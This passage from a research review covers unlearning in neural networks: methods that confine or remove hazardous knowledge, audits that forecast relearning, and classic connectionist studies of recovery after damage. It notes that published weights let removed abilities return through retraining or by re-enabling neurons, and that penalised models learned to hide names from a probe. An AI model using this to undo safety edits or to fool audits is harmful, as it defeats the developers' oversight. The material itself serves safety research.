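In the main tests on these subjects, GRAM let text on each subject change the shared weights about half the time, so removal can succeed without blocking every such change. The researchers also tested a simpler method, which did about as well. They trained a model without the special subjects, froze it, and then taught it each subject through a small removable add-on.

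GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no labels. On the removed subjects, GRAM then did as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, while filtering did as well as one trained with 85%. GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering, but a lot remained. Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, which gives little evidence about what longer training could recover.

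### When the other neurons depend on the removed ones

Even when training confines knowledge to known neurons, the rest of the network may depend on them. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models memorised them. They let the repeated stories change only one group of MLP neurons and the other stories change only the rest. Removing the first group still made the models worse at predicting new stories, and the harm grew as training continued.

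This happens because the memorising neurons were active while the others learned, so the others adjusted to their output. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simplified linear network. Co-adaptation can cause downstream breakage. SGTM guards against it by disabling the dedicated weights while the model trains on text labelled as other subjects.

Ghosal and colleagues' own solution activates all of the shared neurons for each text, plus a fixed, randomly chosen selection from a pool of "sink" neurons, without blocking any gradients. Training on other texts changes the shared neurons and partly undoes what they have memorised about this one. The text's sink neurons are active for fewer other texts, so they retain more of what they memorised. Once the sink neurons predict the text well, little error remains from which the shared neurons could learn the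 same details. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks removed at least half of the models' advantage on repeated stories without making the models worse at new ones.

This result may help explain why backup components form. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads in GPT-2. Sink neurons also switch on and off during training, yet the shared neurons don't develop a full backup for the memorised text. This is probably because a text's own sinks are always on when the model trains on it, so the model never has to predict that text without them. If so, backups form when the model needs an ability during training while a part that supports it is missing, and a developer could avoid creating them by choosing when each part is active.

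In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) compared a sink model with a true control. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, assigning the books their own sinks, and trained the control on the web text alone. They then switched off the books' sinks, fine-tuned both models on part of the books and measured how well they predicted the rest. The two improved at nearly the same rate, so excess recovery was close to zero. When an ordinary model was edited with NPO, a method that trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, fine-tuning reversed the edit in fewer than ten updates.

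Ghosal and colleagues also assigned each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own set of 100 sink neurons from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's sinks removed facts found only in that article but preserved facts that the model could learn or infer from other articles. The result was similar to training the model without the article.

Articles share sink neurons, though, which makes permanent deletion difficult at this scale. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so deleting the neurons of 100 randomly chosen articles would remove about 72% of it (1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰). A company that runs the model on its own servers can avoid deleting neurons by never activating an article's selection again. This does not work if the weights are published, because anyone who has them can turn the neurons back on.

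### Moving knowledge out of a model that already has it

All of these methods require training a model from the start. REX applies similar rules to a finished model. Jin and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. In each layer, they find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, relative to general text. They add a copy of each and weaken the originals.
2. They train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies. General text changes only the original experts, and the copies are off while the model reads it. Attention layers and other shared parts stay fixed.
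3. During this training, they penalise the router if it sends too little hazardous text to the copies or ranks the copies too highly for general text.
4. They delete the copies and apply a light RMU edit to what remains.

The table shows Qwen3.5's scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. For the later training, the researchers used general instructions after removing the life-science material.

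| Treatment | Before later training | After 250 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Best rival method (a full RMU edit) | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Light RMU edit alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Deleting the copies alone | 62.9% | not reported |
| Full REX, later training without the copies | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Full REX, copies reattached for later training and then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

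The small rise to 42.8% therefore depends on having the copies during later training, when they absorb changes related to the hazardous subject. For someone who has only the released model, the relevant rise is from 32.4% to 63.0%, still about 15 points below the rival method's result.

Most of that rise probably came from knowledge left in the model, because the training contained no life sciences and the same training raised the unedited model's score by less than a point. Some of the rise could still have come from better test-taking.

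Deleting the copies lowers the score more than deleting other experts does. In another model, Intern-S2, it lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%. But the copies and the rest of the network hold overlapping knowledge, and each could support much of the ability alone. Without the copies, the rest of Qwen3.5 scored 62.9%. The light RMU edit to the rest of the network lowered that to 32.4%. Reattaching the copies then raised the score to 80.8%, so the copies could supply nearly all of the ability.

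Pretraining methods avoid much of this overlap by stopping the knowledge from spreading. This may be why SGTM recovered about as slowly as a filtered model while REX, without its copies, regained much of what it had lost. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including model size, later training and how recovery was measured, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Damage early and late in training

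The timing of an intervention may matter as well as its location. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures for a number of epochs and then on clear ones. The longer the blur lasted, the less accurate the classifiers tended to end up, even though they all had the same amount of training on clear pictures afterwards. A follow-up by Kleinman, Achille and Soatto found critical periods even in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add.

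*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the original effect in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Early training on blurred images left the network less accurate even after 160 epochs of training on clear ones. Starting with only 1,000 training images instead of the full set caused a larger lasting loss of accuracy.

Researchers disagree about why people have critical periods for language. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) contrasts the explanation that the ability to learn declines on a biological schedule with the explanation that learning a language itself makes the learner less flexible. Artificial networks have no biological schedule, so if they show the same effects, learning alone can produce them.

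In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption by training speech recognition models on one language and then switching them abruptly to another. Traces of the first language persisted throughout the later training, mainly in the lowest layers, which process sounds before the model has identified them as speech units. When trained on their first language again, these models learned it 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it.

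The advantage also held over models whose first language was a related one, so similar sounds alone did not explain it. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had not switched languages. This is causal evidence that the useful traces were in those layers, which comparing relearning speeds alone cannot provide. It also suggests that if an ability is removed by editing only later layers, the model could still relearn it faster than a model that never had it, at least when the ability depends on basic features of the input.

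The head start is small compared with the one RMU left in the Wikipedia test. Prolonged training on something else may remove more of an ability than a brief edit, as Luo and colleagues' work on forgetting also suggests. But speech recognition and knowledge of biology are very different abilities, and these experiments measured relearning differently.

### Cutting connections gradually or all at once

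Pruning deletes a network's less important connections, usually to make it smaller. In *Sparse Training via Boosting Pruning Plasticity with Neuroregeneration*, Liu and colleagues (2021) also tested the effect of timing, by pruning image classifiers at different points in training and measuring how well they recovered with more training. They called this capacity to recover pruning plasticity. Networks recovered easily from small amounts of pruning but often not from very large amounts, which helps to explain why gradual pruning tends to preserve more accuracy than removing the same number of connections at once.

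Recovery also became harder after the learning rate (the size of each update) had dropped. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so a network may recover poorly from late damage only because its updates are smaller. This matters for safety edits because anyone who retrains a published model can raise the learning rate again. These experiments measured overall accuracy after general pruning, so they are only indirect evidence about removing one ability.

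### Networks that become worse at learning

A network may also recover slowly because long training has made it worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of image classification tasks. With standard training methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks and eventually did no better than a linear model. Resetting a small number of little-used units throughout training largely prevented the decline.

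*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for the same decline in GPT-style language models. The researchers trained the models on a sequence of tasks and periodically tested how efficiently each could learn Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence. Models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding token embeddings) all showed evidence of decline, which appeared earlier in the smaller ones. The decline also appeared when the mixture of training languages stayed the same, so it does not require changing tasks.

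Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn as it trains, complicates the measurement of recovery. If an edited model has trained for much longer than its control, it may relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly, which would hide knowledge that survived the edit. A fair control therefore needs a similar amount of training and must lack the knowledge that was removed from the edited model. Researchers could check whether the two models differ in plasticity by teaching both an unrelated subject and comparing how fast they learn it.

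None of these experiments removed the same ability from a language model at several points in pretraining and compared how much of it returned, so it is unclear whether language models have a critical period for compensation or only for first learning an ability.

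## Audits across many edited models

To test whether recovery can be forecast, researchers need to measure many edited models, retrain them, and see how much each recovers. Song and colleagues applied J-Access, a test for traces of a missing answer inside a model, to 398 public models. They then retrained a sample and compared the scores with what the models recovered.

The models come from *OpenUnlearning*, a collection that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) released for comparing unlearning methods. All of them started as the same 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which had learned facts about invented authors. The facts come from *TOFU*, a benchmark for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The edited models were supposed to forget 20 of the authors and remember the other 180. The control is a model fine-tuned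 only on those 180.

The collection covers eight unlearning methods, including gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. Of the other four, IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to reply "I don't know", AltPO trains it to prefer plausible alternative answers, and UNDIAL trains it to imitate its own earlier predictions, but with lower scores for the correct tokens. Each method appears with many settings, such as the size and number of updates.

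### Finding a name inside the model

J-Access measures how often a forgotten author's name can be read from a model's middle layers when the model does not say it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the edited model a question about a forgotten author that doesn't contain the author's name. Set the question aside if the reply includes any part of the name, because ordinary tests would catch that.
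2. Record the residual stream at several middle and late layers while the model processes the question.
3. Multiply each recorded vector h by a matrix J, which estimates what the following layers would turn it into.
4. Convert the result into a score for every token, using the model's own final steps.
5. Count the name as accessible if any of its tokens ranks in the top ten at any of the layers and positions examined.

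The matrix J is a Jacobian averaged over ordinary text. Each entry measures how much one number in a later layer's vector changes when one number in h changes slightly. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix directly to h, without J. That works only if the middle layers represent tokens in the same directions as the last layer, and unlearning can disrupt that match without removing any knowledge.

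The last calculation compares the edited model with the original and the control:

J-Access = (A_edited − A_control) ÷ (A_original − A_control)

A is the share of questions on which the name is accessible, and all three shares are computed on the questions for which the edited model did not output the name. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the name is accessible on 80 in the original model, 20 in the control and 62 in the edited model. J-Access is then (62 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.7. The formula resembles the one for excess recovery, but it uses only measurements taken before retraining.

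Of the 398 models, 85% had more access to the names than the control, and the difference was statistically significant for 73% after correcting for the number of tests. The median J-Access was 0.69, so a typical edit closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the control. Method medians ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for IdkNLL, and J-Access also varied widely within most methods.

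To check that the lens was not simply producing plausible names, Song and colleagues tested it on similar invented authors that the models had never seen and found no such signal. Recalculating J for the edited models made little difference.

### Forecasts for whole models

As in Deeb and Roger's test, Song and colleagues retrained each model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about the others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct wording rose from below half of the original model's overlap to at least half. They then subtracted the control's revival rate.

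The table shows rank correlations with J-Access, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| What they compared with J-Access | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Revival, all retrained models | +0.35 |
| Revival, adjusting for scores on ordinary tests | +0.33 |
| Revival, among models edited by the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, with J-Access also counting other words from the answers | +0.71 |
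| Revival, among models that passed the forgetting test | +0.18 |
| Number of updates needed to recover | −0.70 |

J-Access predicted how fast models recovered much better than how much they recovered. It also predicted differences in recovery between models edited by the same method, so its accuracy did not come only from identifying the weaker methods.

The correlation of 0.18 matters most for a developer, who would presumably release only a model that had passed its tests. A model passed this test if its relative preference for true over false answers was statistically hard to distinguish from the control's. Song and colleagues comment only that the trend among the models that passed remains positive. A correlation this small would need about 120 models to reach the usual 5% level of significance. They retrained only a sample of the 398, and only some of that sample passed, so this is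 weak evidence that J-Access works where a developer would most need it. Models that pass the same test are also more alike, which may have lowered the correlation.

### Forecasts for single facts

J-Access was almost useless for predicting which facts would return. The version of the score that the researchers had specified in advance had an AUC of 0.504, and another version had an AUC of 0.555, where 0.5 is chance. The probability that the edited model gave to the correct answer was a slightly better predictor, with an AUC of 0.582. Adding J-Access to this and other simple predictors improved the AUC by only 0.0002.

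A measure can predict recovery for models and still fail for facts, as in this invented example with 100 facts in each model:

| Model (hypothetical) | Accessible facts that return | Inaccessible facts that return | All facts that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| B | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10% |

Model A has more accessible facts than model B, and more of its facts return. But within each model, accessible facts return no more often than inaccessible ones.

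Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disables a route that the model uses to retrieve many facts, and that retraining on a few facts reopens it for the rest. How far the edit disabled the route would then be a property of the whole model. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that retraining on questions of the same form can bring back names absent from the retraining text. Song and colleagues also retrained and tested on questions of the same form, so J-Access may partly have predicted how easily a model returns to its old way of answering.

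A developer could therefore use J-Access to compare several edits of one model, but not to show that a particular dangerous fact will stay forgotten.

### Transplanting activity between models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) introduced the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* to test whether another model can use what remains in the edited one. They run the same question and answer through the original model, the control and the edited model. At one layer, they then replace the original model's residual stream with the control's, at the positions where the model predicts the key words of the answer. The original model's later layers run as usual, but on a state that lacks the forgotten fact. The fall in the log-probability of the correct words shows how much of the fact that layer's state normally carries.

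They repeat this with the edited model's state. If the edit erased the fact, the log-probability should fall by as much as it did with the control's state. If the fact is intact, it should hardly fall at all. The score for a fact is

UDS = Σ [D_control × (D_edited ÷ D_control)] ÷ Σ D_control

where each D is the fall in log-probability at one layer, and the sum covers the layers where D_control is above 0.05. The ratio in the inner brackets is limited to the range 0 to 1, so that no layer can count as more than fully erased. A UDS of 0 means the fact is intact and 1 means it is erased to the control's level, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to J-Access.

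In one example, a model edited with IdkDPO was supposed to have forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. These are the results at four of its layers:

| Layer | Fall with control's state | Fall with edited model's state | Share erased | Share erased according to the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 11% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 11% | 100% |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 23% | 100% |
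| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 25% | 25% |

Across the layers included in the calculation, UDS was 0.209, while the same calculation with the logit lens gave 0.801. The edit had apparently changed how the middle layers represented the fact. The logit lens could no longer decode it there, but the original model's later layers still could.

To validate UDS, Lee and colleagues used 30 models that had learned about the forgotten authors and 30 that had not. UDS separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, the best of 20 measures, and a threshold of 0.77 divided them most accurately. A model that had never seen half of the forgotten authors scored 0.496.

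UDS uses a control, which a developer who wants to remove pretraining knowledge will rarely have. Lee and colleagues also ranked 150 edited models without the control, by averaging the falls caused by each edited model's states, and the order was almost the same (rank correlation 0.994). The control adds a scale that shows how close each model is to full erasure.

Lee and colleagues also argue that UDS could replace retraining tests, because a model's score changes little after one epoch of retraining on the forgotten facts. But a stable score does not by itself show that models with high scores recover less.

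### Deep edits and edits that hide knowledge

Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that UDS and J-Access broadly agree (rank correlation −0.72), then used UDS to pick deep and shallow edits made by the same methods and retrained the edited models. They also trained new models with a penalty on the accessibility of the forgotten names, to test whether lowering J-Access makes an edit last.

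| Edited model | J-Access | UDS | Share revived after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| New training, no penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| New training, penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
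| New training, penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |

Only the deep edits lasted, even when the same method had produced both deep and shallow ones. How a developer applies a method can matter as much as which method they choose. The comparison overstates how well UDS would work on a typical set of models because it leaves out intermediate cases. The deep RMU edit is also hard to judge without a measure of how useful the model remained, since a badly damaged model may recover little of any ability. The deep gradient-difference edit is better evidence because that model scored higher than its shallow counterpart on the material it was meant to keep (0.56 against 0.44).

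The penalty lowered J-Access but did not remove knowledge. As the penalty's strength rose from 0 to 10, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, while the share of answers revived rose from 0.283 to 0.387. UDS barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to hide the names from the lens. Each setting had only three training runs, so it is uncertain how much revival increased, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced recovery.

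This also helps to interpret the correlations, which might arise because strong edits lower both J-Access and later recovery. The score would then be a useful warning sign even if accessibility did not cause recovery. The penalty changed accessibility more directly, but the expected benefit did not follow. A developer who wants to use J-Access to judge an edit should therefore keep it out of the training objective. Choosing the lowest-scoring of many candidate edits could in principle cause a milder version of the same problem.

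UDS did better in this experiment because the penalty did not distort it. But nobody had trained these models to raise their UDS, so it is unknown whether the score would stay reliable under that kind of training. Intermediate scores also predict recovery only roughly. The IdkDPO model and the model with a penalty of 5 scored 0.81 and 0.78, yet revived 2% and 35% of the answers.

### Forecasts from the change in the weights

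Another approach is to examine only which weights an edit changed and by how much. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose accuracy on the forgotten images was about 50% after unlearning. Retraining on other images alone restored it to nearly 100%, while a classifier that had never seen the forgotten images stayed at 50%. Accuracy recovered less after edits that moved the weights further from their original values.

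However, the distance an edit moves a model's weights can be misleading on its own. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The noise moved the weights almost as far as a successful edit did, but the model's score on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Retraining did not raise the score, because the model had lost almost none of the knowledge.

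They propose a measure called FRAG, which depends on where the changes are. It gives each weight two importance values:

F = |weight| × (input activity on text to forget ÷ input activity on text to keep)

R = |weight| × (input activity on text to keep ÷ input activity on text to forget)

If D is the squared change in each weight, then

FRAG = cosine similarity of F and D − cosine similarity of R and D

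Training can change a weight only when its input is active, so if an edit changes weights whose inputs respond mainly to the forgotten material, retraining on other text will barely change them. This argument is weaker when the retraining text includes the forgotten material.

Even with that material included, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery across 30 models trained on the invented authors, compared with −0.36 for distance. But much of this correlation may reflect the difference between pruning, which some of the models had undergone, and further training, because the pruned models had far higher FRAG scores. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks models edited by further training only coarsely. In their averaged results, RMU had the highest FRAG of the methods that work by further training, and its models recovered the most, although a higher FRAG should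 predict less recovery.

The pruned models are still useful because they link these audits to ablation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues set to zero the 3% of MLP weights most specific to the forgotten authors. They then retrained on both forgotten and retained material and measured extraction strength, which reflects how much of an answer a model can complete by itself. It rose from 0.055 to 0.104 in the pruned model, from 0.105 to 0.742 in the RMU model, and from 0.064 to 0.071 in the control. Although the pruned model recovered less than the RMU model, it had scored lower on material it should have kept, 0.384 before retraining compared with 0.561.

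### How far the results extend

The 398 models share one original model, one small architecture and one set of forgotten authors, so they are not independent tests. A peculiarity in any of these shared features could affect all the results. Larger models or other subjects might produce different correlations.

A more specific concern is how the models learned the facts. Deeb and Roger's experiments suggested that unlearning removes recently taught facts more easily than pretraining knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that process images as well as text. It compares real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and finds that knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed much faster during unlearning than knowledge from pretraining.

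Internal measurements can also vary with the material. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to up to four models and three benchmarks. It measured how much each edit changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights, on the targeted text and on related text the model should keep. The same method could produce a concentrated change in one setting and a widespread one in another. A J-Access threshold chosen using facts about invented authors may therefore be of little use for knowledge of biology.

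It is also unclear whether J-Access would work after ablation. J-Access detects suppressed knowledge, but once a developer has deleted the experts that held an ability, recovery may depend on how easily the remaining parts can learn to replace them. A model with a low J-Access score could still recover the ability quickly.

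## Simulations in small networks and the geometry of relearning

Retraining a damaged network on part of what it lost can bring back the rest. Hinton and Sejnowski described this effect in 1986 in a Boltzmann machine, an early kind of network whose units switch on and off partly at random. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, then explained it geometrically in simple networks.

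They trained a network with 10 input units, 100 intermediate units and 10 output units on 100 pairs of random binary patterns, so that each input pattern produced its partner. Because the pairs were random, knowing some of them did not help in guessing the others. Next they taught the network five new pairs, which disrupted the old ones, and retrained it on half of the original 100. Early in this retraining, the other half improved almost as much. The same happened when they retrained on only ten pairs.

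The network spreads each pair over many weights, and each weight helps store many pairs. Retraining on some pairs therefore pushes the shared weights back towards their old values, which also helps restore the remaining pairs.

### Relearning in a single unit

A single linear unit with two weights shows how this works. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Suppose training has made the output correct, and damage then shifts the weights by d = (d₁, d₂). The error on any input is now

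error = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂

Suppose d = (1, 0.5) and we retrain the unit on the input (1, 0). Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights only in the direction of the input it trains on. It therefore reduces the first coordinate of d to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so d becomes (0, 0.5). The table shows the effect on three inputs left out of the retraining.

| Untreated input | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
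|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | −0.4 |

The first input points in nearly the same direction as the retrained one, and most of its error disappears. The second is at right angles to the retrained input, so its error doesn't change. The third also overlaps with the retrained input, but its error doubles because the two parts of the damage had nearly cancelled each other on this input, and retraining removed only one.

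Such coincidences average out if the damage is equally likely to point in any direction. Retraining then reduces the expected squared error on an untreated input by the share of that input's squared length that lies along the retrained inputs. This share is 0.8² = 64% for the first input, 0% for the second and 0.6² = 36% for the third.

Partial retraining is guaranteed to restore an untreated item completely, whatever the damage, only if the item's input is a weighted sum of the retrained inputs. It also restores every item if the damage lies entirely in the directions that the retrained inputs cover. If d had been (1, 0), retraining on (1, 0) would have repaired the unit for all inputs.

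### How much returns on average

Hinton and Plaut calculated the transfer for a linear unit whose inputs are randomly 0 or 1. At the start of retraining, a small step on one association improves another by an expected 0.25 times as much as a step on that other association itself. These contributions add up. With 50 of 100 associations in the retraining set, the expected improvement on an untreated association, divided by that on a retrained one, is

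(50 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

The top line sums the help an untreated association gets from the 50 retrained ones. The bottom line sums the help a retrained association gets from itself and the other 49. With only ten associations in the retraining set, the same formula gives 0.77.

The ratio applies only to the first steps of retraining, and transfer weakens as retraining continues. Transfer also depends on the inputs. Random patterns of zeros and ones overlap considerably, but if the values are centred on zero, random patterns with many inputs are almost at right angles, so relearning one association does little to restore another.

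Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that some of the recovery can last. They studied a linear unit with n weights that learns no more than n random associations, suffers random damage, and then fully relearns n₂ of them. On average, the squared error on the others falls by a fraction

n₂ ÷ n

A unit with 100 weights that relearns 50 of 100 associations recovers about half of what it lost on the other 50. The associations it doesn't relearn might instead get worse, but the chance that they improve is about 68% with two weights and two associations, and approaches certainty as the numbers of weights and associations increase together.

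Relearning some associations does less to restore the others when the unit has spare weights. If the unit relearns 90 of 100 associations, it recovers 90% of the loss on the other ten when it has 100 weights, but only 9% when it has 1,000. In the larger unit, most of the random damage lies in directions that retraining on the 90 does not change.

The proof also depends on how the weights were damaged. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp considered a unit whose weights all shrink towards zero by the same proportion. Relearning some associations then makes the others worse on average. After shrinkage, the correction for the retrained associations depends only on their own inputs and answers. If those answers are unrelated to the answers for the other associations, the correction just adds noise to the other associations.

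Ablation by deleting weights fits neither case exactly. Deleting a random half of the weights is equivalent to halving every weight and then randomly adding or subtracting that half, so it combines shrinkage with random damage. The deleted weights may also stay at zero during retraining, so the others have to compensate. The two proofs therefore don't establish whether partial retraining will help after an ablation.

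### Training on something unrelated

Training a damaged network on an unrelated task can restore some of what it lost. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, used a network and task like Hinton and Plaut's. They damaged the network's memory of 100 pairs, then trained it only on five new random pairs.

In the first experiment, Harvey and Stone caused the damage by training the network on a different set of five pairs. After one pass through the new pairs, performance on the original 100 had improved in 63% of 380 runs, but the share fell below half after the fifth pass. In the second experiment, they added random noise to the weights instead. Performance improved in 65% of runs after the first pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

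Their explanation treats each possible set of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Damage moves the network a distance r from its original point in a random direction. The new task then pulls it towards another point, at a distance D from the original. In a space with very many dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles. When the network has covered a fraction t of the path to the new point, its squared distance from the original is therefore about

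(1 − t)²r² + t²D²

Suppose the new point is twice as far from the original as the damaged one, so D = 2r. The squared distance from the original falls from r² to 0.8r² when t is 0.2, returns to r² when t is 0.4, and keeps growing. Training on the new task helps at first because it moves the network away from the damaged point, but further training does harm by moving the network away from the original.

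The measured effect was weaker than the geometry predicts. Harvey and Stone point out that real training does not follow a straight line, and that damage caused by training is not random. Many sets of weights may also solve the new task, and the network may move toward the nearest. They counted how often performance improved but not by how much. They also mention that performance might improve because the new training makes the network's outputs less extreme, which can lower the squared error without restoring any memory.

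The same geometry might help explain why meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored Harry Potter trivia in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Weights that move back

Some improvement on untreated items would happen even in a network that had never learned them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call this generalisation and use "recovery" only for improvement that depends on the original learning. Excess recovery is based on the same distinction.

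Atkins and Murre found that networks with a layer of hidden (intermediate) units recovered untreated items even when there was no generalisation. They also tracked all the weights during retraining and found that, when they varied the conditions of learning, recovery was greater where the weights moved further back towards the values they had held after the original training. This is the mechanism Hinton and Plaut had proposed.

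In networks without hidden units, Atkins and Murre did not find recovery separate from generalisation. Stone and Jupp's proof, which concerns such networks, seems to contradict this. The number of items probably explains the difference. The proof assumes no more associations than weights, so relearning some of them does not fully determine the weights, which still depend on what the network learned before. If the retrained items outnumber the weights, they alone determine the weights, and the earlier learning makes no difference.

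### Where the damage falls

A network's recovery also depends on which connections it lost. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, studied this in a network that maps written words to their meanings. Plaut hoped to explain why therapy on some words improves only some patients' reading of untreated words.

The network had learned 40 words of three or four letters. Units representing letters feed a layer of intermediate units, which feed 68 units that each stand for a feature of the word's meaning. This first pass gives only a rough meaning. A loop from the meaning units through a set of "clean-up" units and back then refines it into the exact meaning.

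Plaut removed connections either from the clean-up units to the meaning units (lesions near meaning) or from the letter units to the intermediate units (lesions near spelling). He chose the size of each lesion so that the network still got about 20% of the words right. Otherwise, a difference in recovery might have reflected only how badly each lesion had hurt performance.

After each lesion, Plaut divided the words into two sets of 20, with equal numbers of correctly read words in each, and retrained the network on one set for 50 sweeps (passes through the words). Plaut then restored the damaged weights and repeated the procedure with the sets exchanged. The results are averages over 20 lesions at each site.

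| | Lesions near meaning | Lesions near spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Connections cut at that site | 50% | 30% |
| Words correct after the lesion | about 20% | about 20% |
| Sweeps for treated words to pass 90% | fewer than 20 | more than 40 |
| Untreated words correct after retraining | 68% | no improvement |
| Gain on untreated words ÷ gain on treated words | 0.61 | −0.02 |

The network recovered completely when it was retrained on all 40 words after lesions near the part that represents meaning. Recovery was slower and more erratic after lesions near the part that represents spelling. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the two damaged networks' scores alone.

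Plaut argues that transfer depends on how structured the damaged mapping is, that is, how consistently similar inputs require similar outputs. The clean-up connections perform a highly structured mapping because words with similar meanings need similar refinement, so a correction that helps with "cat" will probably help with "dog". The connections near spelling have to map spelling to meaning, and how similar two words look is unrelated to how similar their meanings are. "Cat" looks like "cot" but means something different, so a correction for one is as likely to hurt the other as to help it.

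Lesions at a third site, between the intermediate units and the meaning units, led to transfer of 24%, which supports this account. The intermediate units have already begun to group words by meaning, so the mapping at this site is partly structured.

The explanation also extends the geometry of the single unit to networks with several layers, where the important factor is whether different words require changes to the damaged weights in similar directions. The same 40 words can require similar changes at one site but not at another.

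### Which items to retrain on

Plaut ran a second simulation to see which words would transfer best. The 40 real words were too few for a fair comparison, so he generated 100 artificial ones, half with meanings close to a common prototype and half with meanings far from it. Each of 70 separate lesions then removed a quarter of the connections between the intermediate and meaning units, which left the network with about 36% of the words correct on average.

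Retraining on atypical words produced more transfer than retraining on typical ones, mainly because retraining on typical words made the network worse at the untreated atypical words. Plaut compares the words to a cloud of points, with typical words near the centre and atypical words around the edge. The average of points around the edge may lie close to the centre, but the average of points near the centre is still far from the edge. Plaut (1996) reports the same effects of lesion site and typicality in a longer article.

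If this holds for unlearning, a test that retrains an edited model only on typical examples could underestimate how much of the removed ability would return after retraining on more varied ones.

### How much damage a network can take

More severe damage leaves less capacity for relearning, but it affects some items more than others. In simulations of reading aloud, a larger network had learned to pronounce almost 3,000 one-syllable words. Deleting 60% of its 100 hidden units reduced accuracy to below 10% on every type of word. Retraining on the whole vocabulary soon brought accuracy back to 80% for most types, but rare words with irregular pronunciations, such as "bowl", took much longer. When the researchers deleted 75% of the units instead, the network eventually read nearly all common words correctly but only about half of the rare irregular ones.

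This pattern fits Plaut's explanation. Regular words follow patterns that many other words share, so training on any of them helps the rest. Rare irregular words get little help from others and little training of their own. Retraining created most of the gap, since the freshly damaged network had done almost equally badly on everything. It may therefore be hard to tell from a test just after the removal which items the network will lose for good.

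The timing of the damage made almost no difference here. The researchers trained some networks for 1,000 epochs, damaged them, and then retrained them for 800. They damaged other networks before any training and then trained them for 1,800 epochs. The two groups ended with nearly the same accuracy on every type of word. Final accuracy seems to have depended on the surviving units and the total amount of training, with no sign of the critical periods that other researchers found in image classifiers.

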